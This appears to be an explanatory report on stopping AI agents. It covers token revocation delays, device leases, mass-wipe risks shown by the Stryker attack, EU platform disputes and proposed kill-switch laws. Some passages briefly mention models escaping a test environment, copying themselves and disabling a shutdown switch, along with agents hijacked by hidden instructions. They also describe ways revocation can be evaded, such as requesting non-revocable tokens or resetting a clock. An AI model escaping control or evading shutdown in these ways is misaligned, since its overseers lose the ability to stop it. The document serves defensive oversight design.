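Many access tokens are signed statements of what the holder may do and until when. A service checks the signature without contacting the login system, so it can keep accepting a token after an administrator has disabled the account. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) puts this delay at up to 90 minutes for Entra ID, Microsoft's login system.

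Services could ask the login system about every token on every request, but Microsoft considers that too expensive at its scale. It also tried much shorter token lifetimes. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, these made services less reliable without eliminating the risks. Microsoft therefore has Entra notify services when something important changes. If the clerk's agent uses her Microsoft account, the process works like this:

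1. The agent gets a token for the company's files in SharePoint.
2. An administrator revokes the account's sessions, and Entra sends SharePoint a revocation event.
3. The agent presents its token. SharePoint finds the event and rejects the token, although it hasn't expired.
4. The agent's software returns to Entra, which asks for a new login.

Microsoft says the second step can take up to 15 minutes. In independent tests, the security firm ERNW, which publishes the Insinuator blog, mostly measured shorter delays. SharePoint and Teams usually rejected tokens within 10 to 40 seconds, Exchange often took up to five minutes, and Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, took from a few seconds to several minutes. ERNW ran only three trials for each combination of service and event, so the figures are rough. Changes to access policies can take up to a day, so an administrator in a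 hurry should revoke the sessions instead.

Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found only 33 that supported revocation events. The software requesting a token also chooses whether to ask for a revocable one. So a thief who has stolen a refresh token, the longer-lived credential used to obtain access tokens, can ask for an ordinary access token that revocation events don't affect.

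Microsoft lets revocable tokens last up to 28 hours because it expects events to end access sooner if necessary. In the tests, 7 of the 33 services issued these longer-lived tokens. If an event that should have cancelled such a token never occurs or doesn't arrive, the token is worse than an ordinary one because it stays valid longer.

Agents with their own accounts get less protection than agents that use a person's account. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* covers accounts that belong to software, but only for requests to Microsoft Graph. An employer that gives its agent a separate account, which is otherwise good practice, may therefore be unable to revoke the agent's access quickly at other Microsoft services.

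### Telling other companies

The clerk's payments service belongs to another company, and Microsoft offers no public interface for outside services to join its scheme directly. A common standard could fill this gap. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops login standards, approved final versions of three specifications for sharing security events. Before that, services that relied on another company's login had no standard way to receive updates after the login, even though a session could last for weeks.

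*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the messages, including ones for a revoked session, a changed credential (such as a revoked certificate) and a device that no longer complies with the employer's rules. They apply to "human or robotic users", so an agent can be the subject of one. If the clerk's phone stopped complying, the employer's management system could notify the payments company, which could then refuse the phone's requests without anybody having to reach the phone.

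The event definitions don't set a maximum delivery time. Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, show that a sender can push events or wait for the receiver to collect them. If the payments company collects events every ten minutes, an event can wait up to ten minutes before the company can act on it. The slides list Apple, Google, Okta and the device-management company Jamf among the adopters, but both sender and receiver have to support the standard, and the receiver still decides how to respond.

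### How a lease would work

Notifying services doesn't stop an agent that is deleting mail or rewriting a calendar on a phone with no signal. A lease does, because the agent needs fresh permission to continue. On the clerk's phone, it could work like this:

1. Part of the operating system, outside the agent, starts a timer and sends the employer's server a random value signed with a device-bound key.
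2. The server checks whether anybody has ordered the agent to stop. If not, it signs a lease that names the agent, the phone, the random value and a duration.
3. The phone checks the signature and the random value, so nobody can supply an old lease or one for another phone.
4. Before each action, the operating system compares the timer with the lease's duration and refuses the action if the time is up.

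The lease timer starts when the phone sends the request, so an attacker who holds back the reply for 20 minutes shortens the lease instead of extending it.

Microsoft already offers something similar for work apps on phones. By default, Intune's offline grace period lets a protected app run for 24 hours without a connection before the user has to sign in again, according to Microsoft. After 90 days, the app removes the work account and its data unless the user signs in. Microsoft's *Define access requirements and conditional launch behaviors* recommends blocking access after 12 hours.

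This arrangement suits a lost phone better than a misbehaving agent. The protected app enforces the limit itself, and its timer starts only when the app is active and detects that it is offline. An agent's lease should run from the last successful renewal. Otherwise, somebody could block only the lease server, and the timer might never start because the agent could still reach the rest of the internet.

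In September 2025 Google introduced a companion role for apps that need to interact offline with its management app on the phone. An employer could perhaps make a stronger version by using such an app to keep the timer, but would still need a way to stop the agent when the time ran out.

### One stop order, with and without a lease

The times and durations in this example are assumed. The clerk's agent and its model both run on her phone, and her employer grants one-hour leases. The phone renews its lease at 09:50, then goes offline until 16:00. At 10:00, her employer orders the agent to stop.

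With the lease, the agent halts by 10:50, 50 minutes after the order. The longest possible delay is the full hour, which occurs if the phone renews the lease just before the order and then goes offline. Without the lease, the agent can keep working locally until the phone reconnects at 16:00 and receives the command, at least six hours after the order.

On Android, the command might not arrive even then, because with the default lifetime it would expire at 10:10. Google's *Method*, the reference page for sending commands to managed Android phones, sets no maximum lifetime, so an administrator who knows the phone is offline should allow several days.

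Services can refuse the agent from 10:00 unless it presents a token issued earlier. The agent can't use such a token from the phone while the phone is offline, but another machine could use one that the agent had passed to it. A one-hour token issued at 09:50 would work there until 10:50. One of Microsoft's 28-hour tokens issued at the same time could work until 13:50 the next day if the service never received or checked for the revocation.

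An agent whose model ran on a server would probably have stopped at 09:50, when the phone lost its connection. The lease matters for agents that don't need a server to decide what to do next.

### The race at reconnection

When the phone reconnects at 16:00, it has to check in with the management server to fetch the stop command. Meanwhile, the agent may send a payment approval it prepared while offline. Without further protection, whether the approval goes out before the agent is stopped depends on which connection opens first.

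Revoking the agent's key at 10:00 mostly removes the race for payments, because a service that checks for revocation rejects the approval no matter when it arrives. The lease, which ran out at 10:50, also helps because the operating system won't let the agent act until the lease is renewed, and the server refuses to renew it. A phone with a longer lease would need an extra rule, such as blocking the agent's network access after a long gap in contact until the phone has checked for orders.

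Neither measure necessarily stops work the agent has already handed to another app. If the agent wrote an email at 10:20 and pressed "send", the message is in the mail app's outbox, and the app will send it at 16:00 under the clerk's login even if the agent has been stopped. To prevent this, an employer would have to empty the outbox before 16:00 or hold mail from the account at its own mail server.

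Cloud agents leave unfinished work as well. NHIMG, an industry group focused on software identities, advises administrators to clear queued jobs and tool calls that could resume later, and to revoke both an agent's current token and its right to refresh tokens. Administrators can do this immediately on a server, but they can't reach the queue on an offline phone until it reconnects, which is also when the queued work starts to run.

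### A clock nobody can reset

A lease is only as reliable as the clock that measures it. If the phone relied on the date and time shown on the screen, the clerk could set the clock back to 09:50 and gain another hour. An agent that could open the settings app might do the same, perhaps just to finish its task.

Phones also count the time since they last started. Changing the displayed time doesn't affect this count, but restarting the phone resets it to zero. The safest rule is therefore to end the lease at every restart and require a new one. If the clerk's phone runs out of battery on the train, she has no agent until she gets a signal, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

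Secure hardware often can't enforce the limit itself because it has no independent clock that keeps time while the phone is off, so the operating system usually has to check expiry dates on keys. An attacker who controls the operating system could ignore the lease, just as they could ignore any other switch on the phone.

### What short leases cost

A shorter lease stops a bad agent sooner, but it also interrupts good ones. Suppose the clerk's phone loses coverage every day from 09:50 until 16:00 and always renews the lease just before.

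| Lease length | When the agent halts after a 10:00 stop order | Time without the agent on a day with no stop order |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10:20 | 5 hours 40 minutes |
| 1 hour | 10:50 | 5 hours 10 minutes |
| 4 hours | 13:50 | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 12 hours | 16:00, if the phone receives the order at once | None |

A one-hour lease might make an offline agent nearly useless for somebody who works underground, at sea or in a rural area, though office workers would hardly notice it. Microsoft advises against an offline grace period of less than 30 minutes, because users might be interrupted every time they open or return to an app.

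Renewing leases early makes agents less likely to stop when a phone briefly loses its connection. If the phone renews a one-hour lease every ten minutes, it always has at least 50 minutes left when it enters a tunnel, and a stop order still takes effect within an hour. Early renewal also gives the employer 50 minutes to repair a broken lease server before agents across the company begin to stop.

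An employer could also set different leases for different actions. A five-minute lease on approving payments disrupts little work, because the payment needs a connection anyway. Turning on the flashlight hardly needs a lease. The difficult cases are actions that can do harm offline, such as deleting files. For these, the employer has to weigh the damage an agent could do in an hour against the work its staff would lose if the lease expired while they were offline.

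A lease can also run out halfway through a task. The agent might have deleted the clerk's old appointments but not yet created the new ones. Ideally, the phone would keep enough of a record for her to undo the deletions.

### Combining the layers

An agent can keep acting until its lease expires, and revoking its key does not stop its local actions, so an employer needs several controls. The table lists the side effects of each control for the clerk's phone.

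| Measure | Who can do it | Does it work while the phone is offline? | What else it breaks | What evidence survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse an action | Owner, operating system or the service | Yes, if the rule is already on the phone or the service enforces it | Legitimate actions that match the same rule | Everything, plus the refused request if somebody logs it |
| Let the lease lapse | Whoever runs the lease server | Yes, once the time is up | The agent's legitimate offline work | Everything on the phone |
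| Revoke the key | Employer, certificate authority or the service | Yes at services that check, but not for local actions | Any other agent that shares the key | The phone's records and the services' logs |
| Disable the app | Owner, or employer on a phone or work area it manages | Yes for the owner, no for a remote order | All of the agent's other tasks | The agent's data, unless somebody uninstalls it |
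| Lock the phone | Owner, or employer if the enrolment mode allows it | Yes for the owner, no for a remote order | The owner's use of the phone until she unlocks it | Everything on the phone |
| Wipe the phone | Owner, or employer if the enrolment mode allows it | Yes for the owner, no for a remote order | Everything on the phone | Only copies held elsewhere |

In the example, revoking the key protects the payments service from 10:00 onward, and the lease ends local actions by 10:50. This still leaves 50 minutes of offline work and anything the agent has queued in another app. A wipe order sent at 10:00 would not take effect for six hours, and it would then erase the record of those 50 minutes.

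Background work can continue after Android's lock command, so locking does less than its place near the bottom of the table suggests. Google describes the command as locking the phone as if its screen had timed out. If the work profile has its own lock, the command usually locks only the profile.

Google's list of commands also includes one that clears a chosen app's data on Android 9 or later. Clearing the payments app's data would normally log the app out, so the agent could no longer use it, but the app would stay on the phone. Clearing the agent's own data would be a mistake in most investigations, because it would erase the agent's history.

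A wipe happens only after the phone acknowledges the command, and an administrator can cancel it until then. In the example, the employer therefore has until 16:00 to cancel the wipe and keep the evidence.

### Withdrawing the model

A model provider can stop an agent without touching the phone, the app or the credentials, if the model runs on the provider's own servers. It can close one customer's account or withdraw the model from all customers, and the agent then fails the next time it calls the model. This is fast and works equally well for agents on phones and in the cloud.

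IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that withdrawing a widely used model could also disrupt critical services that depend on it. People can choose from many other models, and an agent's maker may have set it up to switch providers automatically. Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch was close to impossible today and compared it to shutting down the internet worldwide. He recommended that companies concentrate on the agents they control.

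Some models come with the phone's operating system, such as Gemini Nano on Android and Apple's on-device models. Google or Apple could disable one with an update, but the model would remain on each phone until the update arrived. Several apps may share the model, so disabling it to stop an agent could also remove harmless features such as summaries.

Open weights are model files that the publisher lets anyone download, and nobody can recall them. Google could take the files for Gemma 4, its open-weight model, off its website, but existing copies would still work, and people could go on sharing them. An employer can remove the app that runs the model from a phone it manages. On a private phone, only the owner can remove the app, and another app may be able to run the same files.

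| Where the model comes from | Who can withdraw it | Does withdrawal work on an offline phone? | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's servers | Provider | The agent has already lost the model | Other uses of the same account or model |
| Operating system | Phone or operating-system maker | No, the phone needs an update | Other apps that use the built-in model |
| Downloaded open weights | Nobody, for all copies at once | Only if the owner deletes the files or app | Other apps that use the same files |

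For now, withdrawing a hosted model would probably stop most capable phone agents, since they depend on servers. As models that fit on a phone improve, withdrawing a hosted model will stop fewer agents. Leases and permissions avoid this problem because the operating system can refuse an action regardless of which model planned it.

### Logs and identity on each side

Employers can observe cloud agents much more closely than phone agents. If an agent reaches its tools through a gateway, the gateway can record every call as it happens, outside the agent's control. Okta (2026) added log events in November for when an agent starts a session, requests a list of tools and calls one. Another event records when the gateway refuses an agent that an administrator deactivated after it had received its token. An investigator can match the refusal to the deactivation to confirm that the switch worked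 and that the agent was still making requests.

Android's administrator logs don't show what the agent tapped, and a phone can't send them while it is offline. An employer could also route a phone agent's tool calls through a gateway, as it can with a cloud agent. Okta says its gateway works with any agent that can use the Model Context Protocol to connect to an external server, including coding agents that run on a programmer's own computer. A phone agent that used the protocol would then leave the same records as a cloud agent, but one that works by tapping the screen would not.

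The comparison is more even for identity. A cloud agent can have its own account, separate from every employee's. An employer's system can use SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software, to issue the agent a short-lived identity, so nobody has to store a long-lasting password or key for it. The services the agent calls can tell which agent it is, and the administrator can disable that agent alone. A phone agent that operates apps through the screen looks like the phone's owner to those services.

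Phones are better than cloud servers at proving where a key is, because most can attest that it is in secure hardware. Some cloud servers can do the same, but many cloud agents still use tokens that work for anyone who copies them. After revoking one copied token, an employer still can't be sure that nobody has copied another.

A phone also usually runs one copy of an agent, whereas a cloud platform may run dozens. Google's Android Computer Control allows only one session at a time, which limits how much an agent can do through the screen before somebody notices.

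The phone's main advantage is that its owner is usually nearby. She can see the agent working, press the stop button, take over the task or turn the phone off, all without a connection. She also knows what she asked for, so she may recognise a wrong payment that an administrator would see as one approval among thousands. A cloud agent may work overnight with nobody watching, and its owner needs a connection to stop it.

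This advantage disappears when the phone is in a bag. The clerk on the train could have stopped the second fraudulent payment within seconds only if something had made her look at the screen after the first. If every new account number had required her fingerprint, which the agent can't provide, the payment would have waited until she took out her phone.

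## Who may use the off switch: attacks, owners and law, 2024 to 2026

A user can stop an agent directly on her phone. Anyone stopping it remotely must first sign in to a server, and an attacker who steals an administrator's login may gain control of every phone that server manages. In March 2026, attackers did this to Stryker, an American medical equipment maker, and erased tens of thousands of its devices.

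### The mass wipe at Stryker

Handala, a group that security researchers link to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed responsibility for the attack on 11 March. A source told Krebs on Security (2026) that the attackers appeared to have sent a remote wipe through Microsoft's Intune. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* cites a report that they had first taken over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a Global Administrator account, which controls a company's whole Microsoft environment. The wipe orders came from the real management server, so the devices carried them out like any other order from the employer.

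Early accounts, such as ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems*, described an attack without malware. The attackers needed only Intune for the wipe, but Stryker later found a malicious file that they had used to run commands and hide their activity. MedTech Dive reported that the file could not spread.

Estimates of how many devices were wiped vary widely. Handala claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. TechRadar's *Secure your Microsoft system or suffer the same fate as Stryker* reported that almost 80,000 devices were wiped in a few hours. Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, told investors that the attack had wiped 40,000 laptops. His figure is the most reliable for laptops but leaves out phones, which may partly explain why it is lower than the others.

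Stryker's ordering, shipping and manufacturing stopped for weeks, and some hospitals had to delay procedures. The company told regulators on 9 April that it was fully operational again, according to MassDevice. Its sales grew by 2.6% in the first quarter, after growing by at least 10% in every quarter of the previous year, and one analyst calculated that organic sales were about $317 million below forecasts, as MedTech Dive reported. Stryker kept its full-year forecast.

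Some of the erased phones reportedly belonged to employees. An unnamed worker told the Irish Examiner that everyone with Outlook on a personal phone had lost the phone's contents. Security Risk Advisors' *Stryker Corporation Cyberattack* (2026), a bulletin from the day of the attack, reported that personal phones with Intune work profiles had been factory reset and had lost private content.

The early reports that employees' own phones were wiped are hard to reconcile with Android work profiles, which don't let an employer erase the whole of an employee's own phone. The phones may have been under a broader form of enrolment, such as Apple's device enrolment, or some employees may have lost only their work apps and called that a wipe. The reports are weak evidence that Android's separation of work and personal data failed. The enrolment mode still matters to an owner who trusts her employer,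 because if it permits a full erase, an attacker can use that power even if the employer has promised never to.

### Flaws in the management server

Attackers can also break into the management server. In 2023 they used a flaw in Ivanti's Endpoint Manager Mobile, a product for managing phones, to reach a system that twelve Norwegian ministries shared. In May 2025 Ivanti fixed two more flaws in the product. Attackers were already combining them to run their own code on the server without logging in.

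An attacker who controls such a server can read the details of every enrolled phone and may be able to send commands and apps to them. Requiring a second administrator's approval in the console may not help, because the attacker may be able to bypass the console. The phone would have to check the approvals itself, for example by requiring signatures from two administrators' device-bound keys before it erased anything. Under Apple's management protocol, the phone authenticates the server but not the administrator who chose the command.

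### What the safeguards cost in speed

A week after the Stryker attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) advised organisations to give each administrator of their management systems only the permissions needed for daily work. It also advised them to require sign-in methods that resist phishing and approval from a second administrative account for actions such as wiping a device.

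With the last of these, the server queues an administrator's wipe command only after a second account approves it. At Stryker, the attackers could create administrator accounts, so they might have created the second one too. CISA's list therefore extends approval to changes in administrators' roles, as well as to apps, scripts and settings. One person may also be signed in to both accounts on the same laptop, in which case an attacker who controls the laptop controls both accounts.

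An organisation can limit the rate of bulk commands. If a company allows 20 wipes an hour, an attacker would need nearly 12 weeks to erase 40,000 laptops, and somebody would notice on the first day. But the company would also need 25 hours to erase a stolen shipment of 500 phones.

| Safeguard | What an attacker with one administrator's login can still do | Cost in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
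| Approval by a second account | Anything that doesn't need approval | Waiting for the second administrator |
| Limit on bulk wipes | Erase devices up to the limit | Hours or days to erase many stolen phones |
| Narrow roles | Anything the role allows, on the devices it covers | The administrator with the right role may be asleep |
| Separate account for management work | Anything, if the stolen login is for that account | An extra sign-in |

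Delays matter more for a misbehaving agent than for a lost phone. If the clerk's agent approves one invoice a minute and the second administrator takes 20 minutes to respond, 20 more payments go out. Safeguards should therefore be stronger for actions that are harder to undo. One administrator should be able to revoke an agent's token or disable its app immediately, while a wipe should need two. An attacker could abuse the quick controls by disabling the payments app on every phone, which might stop the company from paying anybody for a morning. Administrators could reverse that, whereas Stryker had to restore tens of thousands of machines.

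Loosening a restriction should also require a second approval, even though it destroys nothing. An attacker who could add an agent to the permitted list on 3,000 phones, or install a new one remotely, could use it to do far more harm than a wipe would.

A lease server would be another target. An attacker who shut it down would stop every agent in the company once the leases ran out, but would not harm the phones or their data. Stealing the key that signs leases would be worse, because the attacker could keep renewing permission for an agent the employer had ordered to stop.

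AI tools are starting to help with device management, so an agent could one day gain access to the off switch meant for other agents. In September 2026 Addigy, which sells management software for Apple devices, set out a plan to give AI access to device management only with an administrator's approval. This keeps a person in control of remote wiping, as long as the administrator reads each request before approving it.

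### Three claims on one phone

Even if the clerk owns her phone, her employer must protect the company data on it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must secure the personal data it handles and normally has 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator. If an agent on the clerk's phone emails a customer list to a stranger, her employer may be held responsible.

American law has given owners little help after a wipe, even though the phone and the photographs on it belong to them. In *Rajaee v. Design Tech Homes*, a Texas salesman sued his former employer for erasing his iPhone, including his private data, shortly after he gave notice. A federal court rejected his claims under two computer laws in 2014. It held that one law did not protect data stored on the phone itself, and that he had not shown the kind of financial loss the other required.

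Work profiles avoid much of this conflict. An employer worried about an agent on the personal side can still block the phone from company data, but the employee decides whether the agent may read her private messages.

Platform makers are the third party with a claim to the off switch. Apple and Google decide which assistants may read the screen or operate other apps, and say they need this control to keep users safe. They also make assistants that compete with the ones they exclude. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest platforms to give rivals the same access to phone features that their own products have, and in 2026 both companies clashed with the European Commission over how this rule applies to agents.

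### Apple's Trusted System Agent

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced Siri AI and said that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it with iOS 27 and iPadOS 27. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), regulators wanted any outside assistant to have direct access to users' private data and direct control of other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple objected that an assistant could then send messages, make purchases and open files without the user's continuing oversight. It cited security research in which attackers hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photographs.

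Apple had proposed a Trusted System Agent, intermediary software through which rival assistants could use the same phone features as Siri AI. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months, but it says the Commission rejected this and every other proposal.

The Commission disputed this account the next day. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that nothing in the DMA prevents Apple from launching new products and that Apple alone had decided to withhold Siri AI. He described the 18-month plan as a request for an exemption, and said that during that time no other AI agent would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users (Associated Press, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). According to Euronews (2026), the Commission also said that Apple had failed to develop a way to give rivals access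 that met EU privacy and security standards, and that Apple could not decide which AI tools Europeans use.

Both accounts include 18 months in which Siri AI would have been available before rivals had full access through the intermediary. Apple considered this a cautious rollout, while the Commission considered it an unlawful head start. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the design would have protected users. The competition department refused a request for the Commission's correspondence and meeting notes about it, according to AsktheEU's *DMA compliance assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"*.

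Passing every assistant's actions through one component has some technical merit, because that component could enforce limits, keep a log outside the agent's control and refuse further actions after a stop order. Zou and colleagues' Agent Kernel does much the same. But Apple would then have a kill switch for its competitors' agents, so the rules on when it could use the switch would matter as much as the design.

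Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had a constructive call on 30 June, according to Stanciuc's *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (2026). Pplware's *Não está fácil! Apple e UE já se reuniram 250 vezes* reported that talks were continuing in early October. In November, mobiFlip repeated second-hand reports of optimism in *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* and guessed that the launch would come in spring 2027, but Apple had given no date.

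### When Google may suspend a rival's agent

Google took the opposite approach and launched Gemini's features in Europe before settling how rivals would get them, according to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026). On 16 July the Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to other companies' AI services, most of them by 1 August 2027. The 11 features include the screen automation that Gemini uses to operate apps.

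The order also limits when Google may switch a rival off. According to The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026), Google may require certification for five of the features, including screen automation and app functions. Independent certifiers will be able to test assistants, and Google must accept their decisions. The tests may cover whether an assistant checks with the user before irreversible actions and how well it resists attacks that override the user's intentions. Gemini must meet the same conditions.

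Google can't revoke a certification that one of these outside certifiers has given an assistant, although it can remove the certifier from the programme. To suspend an assistant, Google needs a consistent body of evidence that the assistant's practices are causing severe and immediate harm. One fraudulent payment by the clerk's agent would probably not be enough. Google must give its evidence to the Commission and the certifiers, and answer any appeal within a month.

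The order gives owners more power than it gives Google. A user can waive the certification requirement for a particular service on a particular phone, and Google may not hide this option in the developer settings. The clerk could therefore let an uncertified assistant operate her apps. The payments company can respond by hiding sensitive screens from the assistant, and the order requires Android to support this. The order also allows, but doesn't require, Google to let app makers block automation in parts of their apps.

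Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the order endangers security by giving outside apps powerful permissions and removing the vetting phone makers do today. The Hacker News pointed out that the Commission added the certification programme after Google objected to an earlier draft. It also noted that Google's own assistant, Gemini, has been vulnerable. The security firm SafeBreach hijacked one of Gemini's Android functions with instructions hidden in notifications, and Google fixed the problem on its own servers in November 2025. Google could not fix rival assistants this way, so suspension matters more for them.

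Competition lawyers worry about Google's power over rivals. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argued that certification gives Google back some of the discretion that the Commission's draft had taken away. The requirement for evidence should limit that discretion, but it also slows Google's response to a dangerous agent. In a fast-moving fraud, the employer's and the payments service's own controls are therefore likely to matter more than Google's.

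### Bills that would require a switch

In 2024, California's legislature passed the first prominent bill on shutting down AI models. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping a model's training and all operation of the model and its modified versions. The duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, which would have excluded one that a user ran independently on a phone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he said it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

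OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House. The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off particular users and shut the model down completely.

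The bill covers AI systems that were developed using computing power worth more than $100 million, are offered to others through a programming interface, hosted service or similar mechanism, and earn the company at least $500 million a year. The Department of Homeland Security would review these definitions within 90 days of passage and every year afterwards.

An emergency shutdown would proceed as follows:

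1. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA and after consulting two other officials, determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, which may be less than a full shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and operating records, notifies users where practicable and confirms that it has complied.
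4. The department verifies compliance through an audit, inspection or similar review.

The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The government would not have its own switch or direct access to the company's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

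Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", however little harm it causes. The bill defines this partly as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could apply if the clerk's agent used a covered model and misdirected a single payment because it followed the supplier's hidden text. The company would have 15 days from learning of the incident to report it. Prompt injections are common enough that CISA would probably have to narrow the definition in its rules to avoid a flood of reports.

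In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a separate AI Emergency Button Act. On 16 September he asked the chamber to pass it by unanimous consent, but fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it by objecting. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), the bill would require a switch in advanced AI models sold in the United States but leave its use to the companies that make them.

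A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, may be closer to what employers need. Two House members announced it on 9 September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Act would ask NIST to develop ways for organisations to find the agents they have, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Employers could use such guidance for small agents as well as for the largest models.

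### Copies on users' phones

The AI Kill Switch Act has no provision for copies on users' devices. An order could stop the clerk's agent if it calls a covered model on a server. A model that runs on her phone will usually fall outside the bill, because small models cost far less than $100 million to develop. The bill might cover a small model derived from an expensive one, since a regulator might count the computing power used for the larger model.

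Under the bill's second test, a company that only publishes model files for download may not be offering them through a "similar mechanism" to a hosted service. The bill directs the department to consider how companies make model weights available when it updates the definitions. A later rule could therefore cover downloads, though it couldn't recall existing copies.

The EU's AI Act instead bases its stopping rules on what people use a system for. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to let a person interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a safe halt. This applies whether the model runs on a server or a phone. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that ranks job applicants on a recruiter's phone would probably need a stop button, but the clerk's agent probably wouldn't, because paying invoices isn't listed as a high-risk use.

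High-risk systems must also record events automatically. Their providers, and the organisations that use them, must keep any logs they control for at least six months. An employer might not control the records on an employee's own phone, especially if only the employee can decrypt them. The Act doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident, so an ordinary file that an administrator can edit could satisfy the recording rule.

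The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Measure | Who would have to be able to stop the system | Does it reach a copy on a phone? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed | Developer | No, unless the developer controls the copy |
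| AI Kill Switch Act, proposed | Large company offering the model to others | Probably not, if the model runs entirely on the phone |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Person overseeing a high-risk system | Yes, if the use is high-risk |

### The dispute over a compulsory switch

Supporters of the House bill argue that companies are releasing agents that could cause catastrophic harm and should have to build a way to stop them in advance. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill as applying only to the most powerful systems. In August, Lieu called for the bill to pass within the year, saying that closed-weight models, whose files the company keeps to itself, were already breaking into other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

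Those companies can already stop serving their models, so the law would mainly require them to keep the controls working and let the government order them to use those controls. That is still valuable, because a company may hesitate to suspend a popular model if it would lose money. But the law wouldn't solve the harder problem of models that run where the company can't reach them.

Paul objected that a broad requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into tools that analyse prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would only delay action. The House bill addresses Paul's objection better than Kennedy's reply did, because its thresholds exclude most software and it directs regulators to consider partial restrictions and a move to backup systems.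 A hospital tool that depends on a covered model could still stop working during a shutdown if it had no backup.

Capable models may also resist being switched off. Semafor noted that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. The bill treats sabotage and concealment as grounds for an emergency order, but an order doesn't help if the model has already disabled the control. That is another reason to keep the switch outside the model. Credentials that expire automatically work even if nobody notices the problem, and Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommended them in IT Brew so that agents don't run forever.

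As the Stryker attack suggests, a switch that can stop a model for millions of people would be a valuable target for Handala or anyone else who wanted to disrupt the businesses using it. The bill does not explicitly require a second person's approval, separate accounts or any other protection for the shutdown controls. CISA could add such protections in its rules, and it already recommends them for device management. As with device management, the strictest approval should apply to the most disruptive actions, so that one employee can still quickly suspend a single dangerous account.

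The bill also gives phone owners very little say. A company can challenge a shutdown order, but a person whose agent is stopped is only notified, and only where practicable. She would have no right to order a stop herself. A rule modelled on California's 2014 theft law, which let the owner control the switch, could require phone makers to provide a stop control that works offline and that no agent can disable. That would help the clerk stop agents far too small for the House bill to cover.
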